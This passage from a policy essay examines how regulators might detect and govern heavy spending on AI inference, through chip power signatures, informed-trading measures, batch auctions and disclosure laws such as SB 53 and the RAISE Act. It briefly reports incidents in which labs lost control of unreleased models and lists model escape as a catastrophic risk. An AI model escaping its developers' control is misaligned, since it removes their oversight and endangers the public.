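| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and non-AI work apart | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% over a full day, with 0.1% false alarms |

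Training stands out because large numbers of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The data center's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests start and finish at different times.

Each detection method has a weakness. An operator who controls the chips can forge their readings, and a probe requires access to the building. A meter on the main power supply avoids the forgery problem, but Kimpson and colleagues have not tested theirs on a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. Hiding from the meter would take much more computation, though. In small training runs, the most effective disguise required 93% to 267% more to reach the same result.

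These methods would not expose a heavy user of inference, because they are meant to detect training and treat inference as harmless. A data center used only to search for flaws in a rival government's software would pass the test. Outsiders could roughly estimate its computing capacity from its electricity use, but a chatbot service with millions of customers might use just as much electricity.

Telling one kind of inference from another is harder. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that does this with 87% to 93% accuracy, but its measurements make the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Even a perfect version would identify only the type of computation, not the question behind it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may come to look more alike, which would make both harder to recognize.

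### Looking for informed trading in prices

Another approach is to look for trades by people who seem to have private information, rather than for signs of heavy computer use. Economists have several measures of informed trading, some based on Kyle's model. Kyle's lambda is the price change per share of net buying or selling, and the Amihud measure is the price change per dollar traded. PIN (probability of informed trading) is estimated from imbalances between buy and sell orders.

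Testing measures of informed trading requires trades known to be informed, so Ahern's *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?* used illegal insider trades. When the inside information was about to become public, only two measures reliably predicted insider trading: the imbalance between buying and selling, and the effective spread (what traders pay compared with the middle of the quoted prices). When the information would stay private for longer, no measure worked, because insiders waited until trading was cheap.

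Even the positive result is fragile. In a 2018 draft, Ahern also found two measures that worked, but only order imbalance worked in both versions. Information from a large inference budget could easily be the longer-lasting kind, such as a pattern in company filings.

Collin-Dufresne and Fos, in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, studied investors who were buying large stakes in companies and later had to disclose them to US regulators in a Schedule 13D filing. These investors knew their own plans, which would affect the share price. Yet when they traded aggressively, Kyle's lambda, PIN and the Amihud measure all indicated little informed trading. A regulator who used these measures to decide which days to investigate would have picked the wrong ones.

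The options market may be more revealing. Options are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, and they can turn a small bet into a large gain. *Insider Trading* (2015) examined 3,586 illegal insider trades documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Options data gave a strong signal of these trades, compared with a weak one from stock-market data, and the most reliable measures combined trading volumes from both markets. Options data helps only when the informed trader's activity reaches the options market.

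Nobody can say how many trades based on heavy inference any of these measures would miss, or how many ordinary traders it would wrongly flag. Researchers can test the measures against informed trades identified from insider-trading cases and Schedule 13D filings, but there is no public list of trades that came from a $10 million inference budget.

Outsiders also can't tell from a profitable trade where the idea came from. The trader may have had a tip, better data, a clever analyst, a large inference budget or good luck. If 1,000 funds each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row by luck alone. Investigators can prove insider trading by finding the phone call or message that passed on the secret. A fund that works something out from public filings receives no such message, and its only record of the reasoning may be text it has no duty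 to keep.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator gets usage records for 100,000 large accounts and that 1 in 1,000 is of interest, perhaps because the customer is secretly using inference to attack a rival's software. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of these accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Of interest | 100 | 90 |
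| Not of interest | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged accounts, fewer than 2%, are of interest. If an investigator needs one day per account, checking them all would take about 20 years of work. The other 4,995 customers would needlessly have to explain confidential research to the government.

The same arithmetic applies to the hardware studies. When Rahman and Tajdari's system classified a run as training, it was right 97% of the time, but well over half of the runs in their data were training. If only 1 in 1,000 runs were training, a system with the same error rates would be right about only 3% of the runs it classified as training.

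A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Such a test, if equally accurate, would reduce the 5,085 flagged accounts to about 331, of which 81, or roughly one in four, would be of interest. Two tests for high token use would not achieve this, because they would flag the same busy software companies. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining a jump in inference with an automated warning about the content, and inspecting the text only if both occur and the customer has no legitimate explanation. For a suspected trading advantage, the second test could be a check of the fund's trading records, which a financial regulator may already have the power to demand.

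## Batch auctions and other changes to market rules

If market rules made heavy spending on inference pointless, a regulator would not need to find out who was doing it. In stock trading, the best-known proposal of this kind is the frequent batch auction, which Budish, Cramton and Shim recommended in 2015 to end the race for speed. An exchange would collect orders over a short interval and execute them together at one price, instead of processing them one at a time.

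### How the auction works

Suppose an exchange holds an auction in a company's shares every second:

1. During the second, traders can send, change or cancel orders. They cannot see each other's new orders, and nothing trades.
2. When the second ends, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price.
3. It sets the price where supply meets demand, which is where the most shares can trade.
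4. Buyers who offered more than this price and sellers who asked for less all trade at this one price.
5. If there are too many orders at exactly this price, the exchange shares out the trades in proportion to the size of each order. It ignores when the orders arrived.
6. The exchange publishes the result and the next interval begins.

For example, suppose one buyer wants 300 shares at up to $100.03, another wants 200 at up to $100.01, and a third wants 400 at up to $99.99. One seller offers 100 shares at $99.98 or more, two offer 300 each at $100.01 or more, and a fourth offers 200 at $100.04 or more.

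| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.04 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| $100.03 | 300 | 700 | 300 |
| $100.01 | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| $99.99 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| $99.98 | 900 | 100 | 100 |

The exchange sets the price at $100.01, and 500 shares trade. The buyer who would have paid $100.03 saves two cents a share, and the seller who would have taken $99.98 gains three. The two sellers at $100.01 supply the other 400 shares, 200 each, even if one sent its order at the start of the one-second batch and the other at the end. In continuous trading, the earlier seller would have sold all 300 of its shares before the later one sold any.

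Citadel Securities (2022), in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?*, points out that sharing trades in proportion to order size rewards larger orders. If one of the two sellers had offered 600 shares instead of 300, it would have sold 267 instead of 200, but it would also have risked selling more than it wanted to.

### What a tiny lead is worth

In the earlier example, a market maker's offer to sell 10,000 shares at $100.01 goes out of date when the shares' value jumps to $100.06. In continuous trading, the market maker has to cancel the offer before any sniper's order arrives, but in a batch auction it only has to cancel before the interval ends.

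If the market maker is 50 microseconds slower than the snipers, they can trade against its outdated quote only when the news comes so late in the interval that their orders arrive before the auction and its cancellation doesn't. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022), in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, give the fraction of the interval in which this can happen as δ/τ, where δ is the difference in speed and τ is the length of the interval. With one-second auctions, that is 1/20,000. At the rate of races measured in London, the 50 microseconds would matter about once every 37 trading days for each large company's stock.

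Even then, the snipers have to compete with each other on price instead of speed. If nine of them each want 10,000 shares and only 10,000 are for sale, they bid the price up to about $100.06, and the market maker loses almost nothing. This doesn't work if only one firm is fast enough to catch the old offer, because that firm can still buy at $100.01. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2021), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, find that faster trading brings more snipers into each auction, which increases competition between them and narrows the spread.

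If market makers no longer lose money to snipers, they can charge investors less. In a paper quoted in Markets Media's *Batch Auctions Combat HFT*, Budish predicted "narrower spreads, deeper markets, and increased social welfare".

A longer interval between auctions makes speed less valuable, but traders have to wait half the interval on average. It also delays the effect of news on prices, since nothing trades between auctions. In a simulation in Aldridge (2026), *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traders were 52% better off in total on an ordinary exchange than in batch auctions, partly because auctions made impatient traders wait. That result depends on the assumed loss from waiting, and few investors would lose much by waiting half a second. When Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, matched a sequence of orders from a continuous market in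 one-second auctions, the trades and prices were nearly the same. Two other studies cited by Eibelshäuser and Smetak put the best frequency at around two auctions a second.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Until 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange to use auctions throughout the trading day. Between 2010 and 2014, it cut the auction interval from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the shorter interval improved the market overall. On March 23, 2020, the exchange switched to continuous trading, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare the two systems in the same market.

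The timing makes the change hard to study. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that day that a sell-off at the start of the pandemic had wiped out US$340 billion of market value in two weeks. A state fund had just promised up to NT$500 billion (US$16.5 billion) to support share prices, and the regulator had tightened its rules on short selling. The exchange also introduced new order types on the same day, including orders to trade at any available price. A simple comparison of the months before and after could not separate the effects of all these changes.

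*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) therefore compares the exchange's 100 largest companies with similar companies in South Korea, which had responded to the pandemic in much the same way. The main comparison leaves out February to April 2020, but including those months did not change the direction of the results. Citadel Securities, which profits from continuous trading, used Hong Kong for comparison and reached the opposite conclusion.

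| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Shares studied | 100 largest companies | All listed companies |
| Period before the switch | November 2019 to January 2020 | The year before |
| Period after the switch | May to July 2020 | The year after |
| Cost of trading | 5.1% higher | Lower by 0.08 to 0.2 basis points |
| Shares on offer | 3.4% fewer at the best price | More than twice as many across the five best prices |
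| Volatility | 5.4% higher, from daily highs and lows | 18% lower, over two-minute periods |
| Trading volume | 5.8% higher | 15% higher |

Indriawan and colleagues split the cost of trading into two parts. Adverse selection, which is what market makers lose when prices move against them in the 15 seconds after a trade, rose from 4.7 to 8.4 basis points, as the theory of sniping predicts. The remainder, which covers market makers' other costs and their profits, fell from 17.7 to 15.1 basis points. The total therefore rose by about 1.1 basis points. Someone who buys and later sells NT$1 million of shares would pay about NT$110 more, compared with the NT$3,000 that Taiwan charges in tax on the sale.

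The size of the increase is less certain once the study allows for what happened in Korea. It then estimates that adverse selection rose 36.4% and the remainder fell 10.9%. Applied to the averages before the switch, those percentages mean a rise of 1.7 basis points and a fall of 1.9, so trading would have become slightly cheaper. That is inconsistent with the 5.1% increase in total cost, which the study estimated separately. The evidence that market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders is stronger than the evidence that investors paid more.

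Citadel Securities' measure of cost has a more basic problem. The firm argued that auctions have no publicly quoted spread, so it used volatility over two minutes instead, which fell from 1.47 basis points to 1.39. From this it estimated that investors saved NT$550 million a year, or NT$8 for every NT$1 million traded. But volatility can fall without trading becoming cheaper, and the year before the switch included the March sell-off. Indriawan and colleagues measured the spread more directly, from the orders left over after each auction, and got about 22 basis points, roughly 15 times the volatility figure.

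Citadel Securities also overstated the effect on volume. Trading grew by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, and the firm subtracted 80 from 95 to get 15%. Relative to Hong Kong, Taiwan's volume grew by 8% or 9%, which is closer to the other study's 5.8%. The two results on the number of shares on offer may both be right, since the number could fall at the best price and rise at prices further away.

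Riccò and Wang studied the same switch and found in a 2020 draft that spreads were narrower under auctions, according to Eibelshäuser and Smetak. Aldridge reports that in the 2026 version, written with Lee, they found that continuous trading made shares in small and medium-sized companies easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but had little effect on the accuracy of large companies' prices. Faster traders got more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more than before.

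Auctions may therefore suit heavily traded shares better than others. Indriawan and colleagues also found that costs rose for the most heavily traded companies in their sample and did not change for the least traded, which fits the theory that sniping is more common where there is more trading. Citadel Securities reported the biggest improvements in the most heavily traded shares, but mainly in the number of shares on offer. None of the studies can fully separate the effects of the switch from those of the pandemic. Taiwan's five-second auctions were also much slower than those most researchers now recommend.

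### Auctions in Europe and speed bumps

European exchanges hold frequent auctions, usually called periodic auctions, alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after the EU limited dark pool trading in 2018, though they accounted for only about 1.5% of trading volume in January 2019.

Most of these auctions did not set their own prices. According to Aldridge, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found in 2019 that 99.9% of the orders took their price from another market, and that about 80% traded at the midpoint of that market's spread. These auctions therefore can't show how well auctions would work without a continuous market to copy prices from.

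Zhang and Ibikunle (2023), in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, used the limits on dark pools to study what happened when more trading moved to periodic auctions. Adverse selection fell, as Budish and colleagues had predicted, but shares became harder to trade and their prices less accurate. Indriawan and colleagues warn that adding auctions to a continuous market may mostly change who trades where, so the result might differ if auctions replaced continuous trading entirely.

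Frequent batch auctions have continued to grow. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), also by Aldridge, cites an April 2026 ESMA document that shows continuous trading on public exchanges declining between 2022 and 2025. Some of this trading moved to frequent batch auctions, and some moved to closing auctions and firms that trade directly with their clients. ESMA is concerned that traders have too little information about orders before an auction, which may distort prices.

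The American exchange IEX instead uses a speed bump, which delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. The delay protects orders whose prices the exchange itself updates, because the exchange can change them while a sniper's order is waiting. It does not help a market maker cancel an order before the sniper reaches it, because the cancellation is delayed by the same amount. Delaying only snipers' orders would give market makers time to cancel, but the exchange would have to decide which orders to slow down.

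A speed bump needs to last only slightly longer than the advantage it is meant to remove, but no practical delay would be long enough to offset a firm's month-long search.

### Why exchanges keep continuous trading

Eibelshäuser and Smetak summarize Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) as arguing that exchanges have little reason to end the speed race because they profit from it. If being a microsecond faster gave traders no advantage, few firms would pay for fast data feeds or for space next to the exchange's computers.

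Exchanges also charge fees on the many trades that sniping produces. In Taiwan, volume rose after the switch even though trading apparently became more expensive. A later abstract of the same study, *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), reports that the exchange lost some ordinary trading but gained more from arbitrage. In London, races made up a large share of trading, so an exchange that ended them could lose a substantial part of its business.

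By late 2021 only one company, Cboe, had permission to run frequent batch auctions for American shares. It planned to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges, alongside continuous trading. Regulators could require all exchanges to switch together, so that none lost business to a rival that kept continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues urge caution about this, because auctions would probably reduce adverse selection but might raise market makers' other costs.

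AI providers have a similar interest in speed. They charge more for faster service, so they would not gain from a rule that made a fast answer worth no more than a slow one.

### When some traders know more

The case for auctions is weaker when some traders have private information, the advantage a large inference budget is most likely to give them. Eibelshäuser and Smetak added informed traders to the model of Budish and colleagues and found that auctions can then cost investors more than continuous trading.

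In their example, a seller has two shares. Some buyers know something good about the company, so each buy order is a sign that the shares are worth more. Each share is worth $1 if one order arrives during the auction and $2 if two arrive. Both cases are equally likely, and the seller has to set its prices without knowing which will happen.

The fair prices would be $1 for the first share and $2 for the second. But the seller can ask $1.50 for the first share without losing the business to a rival. Suppose a rival offers a share at $1.49:

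- If one order arrives, the rival sells for $1.49 a share worth $1, and gains 49 cents.
- If two orders arrive, the seller's $1.50 offer is now the second-cheapest and sets the price for both shares. The rival sells for $1.50 a share worth $2, and loses 50 cents.

The rival loses half a cent on average, so it stays out. The seller makes 50 cents when one order arrives and breaks even when two do. In continuous trading, the seller could raise its price after each order, and competition would remove this extra profit.

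Each system therefore has its own avoidable cost. For continuous trading, their results imply an average cost per unit of time of

J · λ_ord · λ_pub / (λ_inf + λ_ord + λ_pub),

where J is the size of a price jump and the three λs are how often ordinary traders arrive, public news arrives and informed traders arrive. Without public news there is nothing to snipe and the cost is zero. The avoidable cost of auctions does not depend on public news, but it rises with informed trading. If one ordinary trader and one informed trader arrive per interval on average, the model's formulas imply that auctions are cheaper only when public news arrives more than about 0.4 times per interval.

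This result is theoretical and rests on some fragile assumptions. Informed traders in the model always accept the best available price. Eibelshäuser and Smetak note that if these traders could name their own price, there would also be an outcome with no extra cost. They also propose a simple fix, letting sellers make their prices depend on how many orders arrive. A seller could then offer one share at $1 or two at $2 each, and rivals could safely undercut anything higher.

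Fixing the auction would not remove the informed trader's advantage. Suppose a fund has spent a month and $10 million on inference to forecast a company's earnings, and wants to buy 20 million shares the day before the announcement. A trading day of six and a half hours has 23,400 one-second auctions, so the fund could buy about 855 shares in each. Its rivals would have an extra second to react to public news, but they wouldn't have the forecast. By the δ/τ rule, an auction would have to last more than a month to offset a month's lead, and nobody could trade until it ended.

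### Where batching could still help

Batching could help when several firms use AI to react to the same announcement. Suppose two funds have a model read a company's earnings report as soon as it appears. One pays its provider extra for a faster mode and gets an answer in 4 seconds, while the other gets its answer in 10. In continuous trading, the faster fund has 6 seconds to trade before its rival, and one-second auctions would hardly change that.

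If the exchange instead stopped trading at the time of the release and held an auction one minute later, both funds could take part and the faster mode would give no advantage. Aldridge cites theoretical work by Du and Zhu that supports this approach for scheduled news, with the best number of auctions equal to the number of announcements. For unexpected news, Du and Zhu recommend much more frequent trading. Companies often publish earnings while the market is closed, and the auction that opens the next trading day already works this way.

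The fund with the larger budget might still win, because in one minute it could run thousands of copies of the model in parallel and combine their answers into a better forecast. The auction would still reward accuracy but no longer reward speed. That is an improvement, because other people benefit more from an accurate forecast than from one that arrives 6 seconds sooner.

The same idea applies to contests outside finance that reward whoever submits first. Many companies pay a bounty to the first person who reports a software flaw. If two teams find the same flaw a day apart, only the earlier one is paid. A company could instead treat all reports in the same calendar week as simultaneous and split the bounty. The two reports would fall in different weeks only one time in seven, so a day's lead would usually be worth nothing. The company would still receive each report immediately and could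 start work on a fix.

Teams often seem to report the same flaw at nearly the same time, judging by the duplicate reports of Linux flaws. But splitting the bounty would encourage a team to submit the same flaw under several names, just as proportional sharing encourages traders to send larger orders. Paying for the most useful report of the week would avoid this and give teams a reason to use their inference for a better explanation or a working fix.

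Patents would be harder to batch. If a patent office treated all applications filed in the same week as simultaneous, it would need another way to choose between them, and a firm that designed its turbine blade three months before anyone else would still get the patent.

### Auctioning the computing capacity

Auctions could also decide who gets scarce computing capacity. The trading company OneChronos and the auction-design firm Auctionomics have worked on a market for time on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Unlike a batch auction for shares, which makes a small lead in time worthless, an auction for GPU time allocates it to whoever will pay the most.

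Suppose a cloud company auctions 100 blocks of GPU time at a single price. A hedge fund wants 80 blocks and would pay up to $50,000 for each, a drug company wants 40 at up to $20,000, and a university wants 30 at up to $5,000. The price settles at $20,000. The fund gets 80 blocks, the drug company gets 20 and the university gets none.

This is efficient if what each bidder would pay reflects the value of its work to society. But the fund may be willing to pay $50,000 because it expects to make more than that at other investors' expense, while most of the benefit of the university's research may go to people who aren't bidding. The auction would then give most of the chips to the least useful project.

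An auction would still have some advantages over a fixed price. If the cloud company charged $5,000 a block, the three customers would want 150 blocks, and the company would have to choose among them, perhaps by serving whoever asked first, which would start another race. The auction avoids this and reduces the fund's expected profit, because the fund pays $1.6 million for its 80 blocks instead of $400,000. But that money goes to the cloud company, not to the investors on the other side of the fund's trades.

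## Disclosure requirements

Changing the rules of an exchange or a bounty program can make a small head start worthless, but it does little about a fund that has spent a month working something out in secret. Lawmakers could instead leave those rules alone and require heavy spenders to reveal something about their use of AI. "Disclosure" could mean at least four duties. A provider could report its largest customers to an authority in confidence. A user could publish its yearly spending on inference, or declare that it is using AI in a particular deal or contest. A laboratory could report how much it uses its own models.

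### Reporting the largest customers in confidence

A disclosure rule could require each provider to give a regulator a monthly list of every customer that had bought more than $1 million of inference in the past year, with the amounts. The regulator would add up each customer's purchases across providers, because a firm that spends $9 million with each of five providers would otherwise look like five medium-sized customers. This would cost little, since a provider with $20 billion in yearly revenue can have at most 20,000 customers above that threshold and already invoices them. Cloud companies that resell models would have to report too. The rule would not cover a firm that runs an open model on its own chips, and a regulator could not easily catch a provider that left a customer out.

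The regulator would learn which customers spend heavily on inference, but not what they found. It could check whether a fund's spending had jumped before a profitable trade, or ask why an unknown company was suddenly buying as much inference as a bank. It could also publish anonymous totals, such as the share of all inference that the hundred largest customers buy. People on the losing side of a trade would benefit only if the regulator acted on this information.

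Many American hedge fund managers already report their borrowing and main exposures confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form PF, and the SEC could add a question about inference to that form. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models, but the proposal did not cover inference.

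The main drawback of requiring disclosure is that the information could leak. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and took companies' unpublished earnings announcements. The SEC alleged in 2019 that traders had used them to make at least $4.1 million. With a list of heavy spenders, a government would also know which companies were doing the most ambitious research, and it would probably leave its own agencies off the list.

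### Publishing total spending

Listed companies could publish their yearly inference spending, as they now do for research and development. Researchers would gain most, because they could follow every heavy spender, including those that failed or succeeded quietly. Shareholders could ask whether the money was well spent. Anyone trading against the company would learn little from the figure, because a fund that spent $10 million on one earnings forecast and $8 million on office work would report only the $18 million total, months later.

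Companies would also have a lot of freedom in what they counted. Many buy inference as part of other software, such as an accounting program with a built-in model, and those with their own chips pay for electricity and equipment instead of tokens. Research spending still has the same problem after decades of reporting. *Missing R&D* (Koh and Reeb, 2015) found that 10.5% of the companies that reported no figure for research still received patents.

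### Declaring AI use in a deal or contest

With a declaration, the person most likely to lose would know about the other side's advantage. In Anthropic's experiment with bargaining agents, people with the weaker agent got worse prices without noticing. A seller who knew that the buyer's agent ran on a stronger model could switch to the same model or bargain in person. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Companies don't have to reveal which model they use or how much inference it runs.

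A contest organizer could ask every entrant to state which model they used and how many tokens it used, as Anthropic did voluntarily for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This takes almost no effort and lets readers judge whether a result came from skill or from a large budget.

The same duty would do serious harm on a stock exchange. If a fund had to announce that its order was based on a $10 million forecast, sellers would raise their prices at once and the fund would earn nothing for its research. Funds would then stop paying for such research, and prices would lose whatever accuracy it had added. Declarations also stop being useful once almost everyone uses AI, because people can't tell which deals to worry about if every deal carries the same notice.

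### Reporting a laboratory's own use

A laboratory could report how many tokens its staff and agents use, on which unreleased models, and for what broad purpose. OpenAI has voluntarily published some of this, including its median researcher's daily use. An authority that collected these figures from every laboratory could see whether internal use was growing faster than sales to customers, and whether a laboratory was using an unreleased model for months before anyone else could pay to use it.

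Disclosure addresses Toby Ord's main worry, which is about laboratories and their home governments. It could also reveal safety problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained in a September 2026 letter to the Senate that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

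Only a few companies would have to file, and they already collect the data. But the figures would be unusually sensitive, since a sudden rise in the use of one unreleased model would show rivals that the model is good.

### What current law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the EU, California or New York requires a customer to report its inference spending, or a provider to report its largest customers. American securities rules do not specifically require either disclosure. The AI laws apply to companies that develop models, and so would the bills before Congress.

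| Rule | Status | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Document training and testing, and report serious incidents for the most powerful models |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, and send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same, and also file a statement of owners and contacts |
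| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet federal safety standards and let government evaluators test models before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | Undergo evaluation by independent organizations |

The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on criteria other than the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, including how many businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The law therefore considers how many customers a model has, but not whether one of them buys a thousand times more than the rest. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the EU requires developers to disclose to regulators some information that California requires them to publish.

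California treats a laboratory's internal use differently from its public releases. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, published by Public.law, requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its most powerful models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The full act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts these assessments from the state's public records law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an amendment replaced public disclosure of the assessments with confidential summaries.

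The summaries cover catastrophic risk, not the amount of inference. A catastrophe means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, through causes such as a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk. A laboratory that spent $100 million on inference to get ahead of its competitors would therefore have nothing to report unless the work created a catastrophic risk.

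New York's law, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce it, and large developers will pay the cost. The office can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask laboratories how many tokens they use internally, but a report meant to protect share traders would be much harder to justify as a safety measure.

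The penalties are also too small to deter secrecy. New York's fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A fund that expected to make $10 million from a secret forecast would still expect a profit after paying either fine.

In Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring reports on a laboratory's own inference. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from leading laboratories. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". If those inputs included inference by research agents, the government would need to know how much each laboratory used.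 Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Earlier proposals also imposed no duties on most users. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 set requirements based on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A House draft from June left most companies that only use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The closest provision to a duty on users is in the draft Great American AI Act, which would require disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

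Securities filings contain little information about spending on inference. A listed American company has to discuss costs that are important to investors, but inference has no line of its own and can be included in research, cost of sales or administration. A new accounting standard, which applies to financial years starting after December 15, 2026, makes companies break down their expenses into categories such as pay and depreciation, but purchased computing is not one of them. A listed provider must disclose when a single customer brings in at least 10% of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. For a provider with $20 billion in revenue, that customer would have to spend at least $2 billion. Private hedge funds do not file company accounts of this kind with the SEC.

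### A declaration of a model's maximum budget

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), recommends an "inference budget declaration", which sounds as if it would fill this gap. A provider would state the largest reasoning budget that anyone can set for a single call to its model. Auditors would check the figure against signed technical specifications and detailed logs. Safety testers would then run the model at that maximum, and providers would keep a record of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses.

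The proposal addresses a weakness in rules based on training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. If a tester runs such a model with a small inference budget and a customer later runs it with a large one, the test may miss dangerous capabilities.

The declaration describes the model, not how much inference each customer buys. Suppose a provider declares a maximum of 100,000 output tokens per call. Under that same declaration, at Claude Fable 5.2's price, a firm with $10,000 can make 2,500 such calls and a firm with $10 million can make 2.5 million. Caparelli Piochi recognizes that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task, so the total can far exceed what a test of a single call would cover. For open models, whose providers do not control how people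 run them, the proposal relies on a statement published with the model.

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a similar gap. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, developers would have to declare training runs above 10²² operations and could not do runs above 10²⁴. The duty to declare applies to training, so it would not cover someone who used a large amount of compute to run a permitted model.

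### When companies had to tell everyone at once

Financial regulators have tried mandatory disclosure on a large scale. Until 2000, American companies often gave important news to favoured analysts and investors before the public. The SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect that October, banned this. A company that shares such news intentionally must now publish it at the same time, and one that shares it by accident must publish it promptly.

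After Regulation FD, the people whom companies had favoured lost much of their advantage. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2004) found that analysts' reports moved share prices 28% less than before. *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure* (Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman, 2004) found that the part of trading costs that protects market makers against better-informed traders fell. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found that companies published more forecasts, although many people had feared they would disclose less. It also found that prices before earnings announcements were, if anything, more accurate.

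Regulation Fair Disclosure may have hurt small companies. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that analysts shifted their attention away from small companies, which then had to offer investors higher returns. All of these results are less certain because American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions within months of the change, and technology shares were crashing.

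The SEC at first exempted credit-rating agencies from Regulation FD, so companies could keep sharing private information with them. *Informational Effects of Regulation FD* (Jorion, Liu and Shi, 2005) found that changes in credit ratings moved share prices more after the rule took effect than before. Anyone whom a disclosure rule still allows to see private information gains from everyone else's exclusion, and that would include an official with a confidential list of heavy spenders on inference.

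Regulation FD is an imperfect guide to inference because it stopped companies from selectively giving out information, while a heavy spender on inference pays to work it out. A fund can still combine thousands of public filings and trade on what it finds. Mohanram and Sunder (2006), in *How Has Regulation FD Affected the Operations of Financial Analysts?*, found that analysts did more of their own research once companies could no longer give them private information. If so, the regulation may have increased the value of a large inference budget.

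### When funds had to show their holdings

Rules on investment funds are a closer comparison, because they make investors reveal something they paid to find out. American managers of large share portfolios have to publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. A rival can then buy the same shares without paying for the research.

In *Copycat Funds*, Frank, Poterba and colleagues (2004) simulated funds that copied the latest reported holdings of expensive mutual funds in the 1990s. The copies earned slightly less than the originals before fees and about the same after them, because the copies had no researchers to pay. In 2004, the SEC began requiring mutual funds to report their holdings four times a year instead of twice. Verbeek and Wang (2013), in *Better than the Original?*, found that copying worked better after this change.

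*Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance* (Agarwal, Mullally and colleagues, 2015) examined the same change. Shares that mutual funds owned heavily became easier to trade, which helped other investors. But the best-informed funds' performance got worse, especially if they held shares that outsiders found hard to value. The rule therefore moved money from those who did the research to those who traded with them or copied them. That weakens the incentive to do research, though the study did not show how much less research the funds did.

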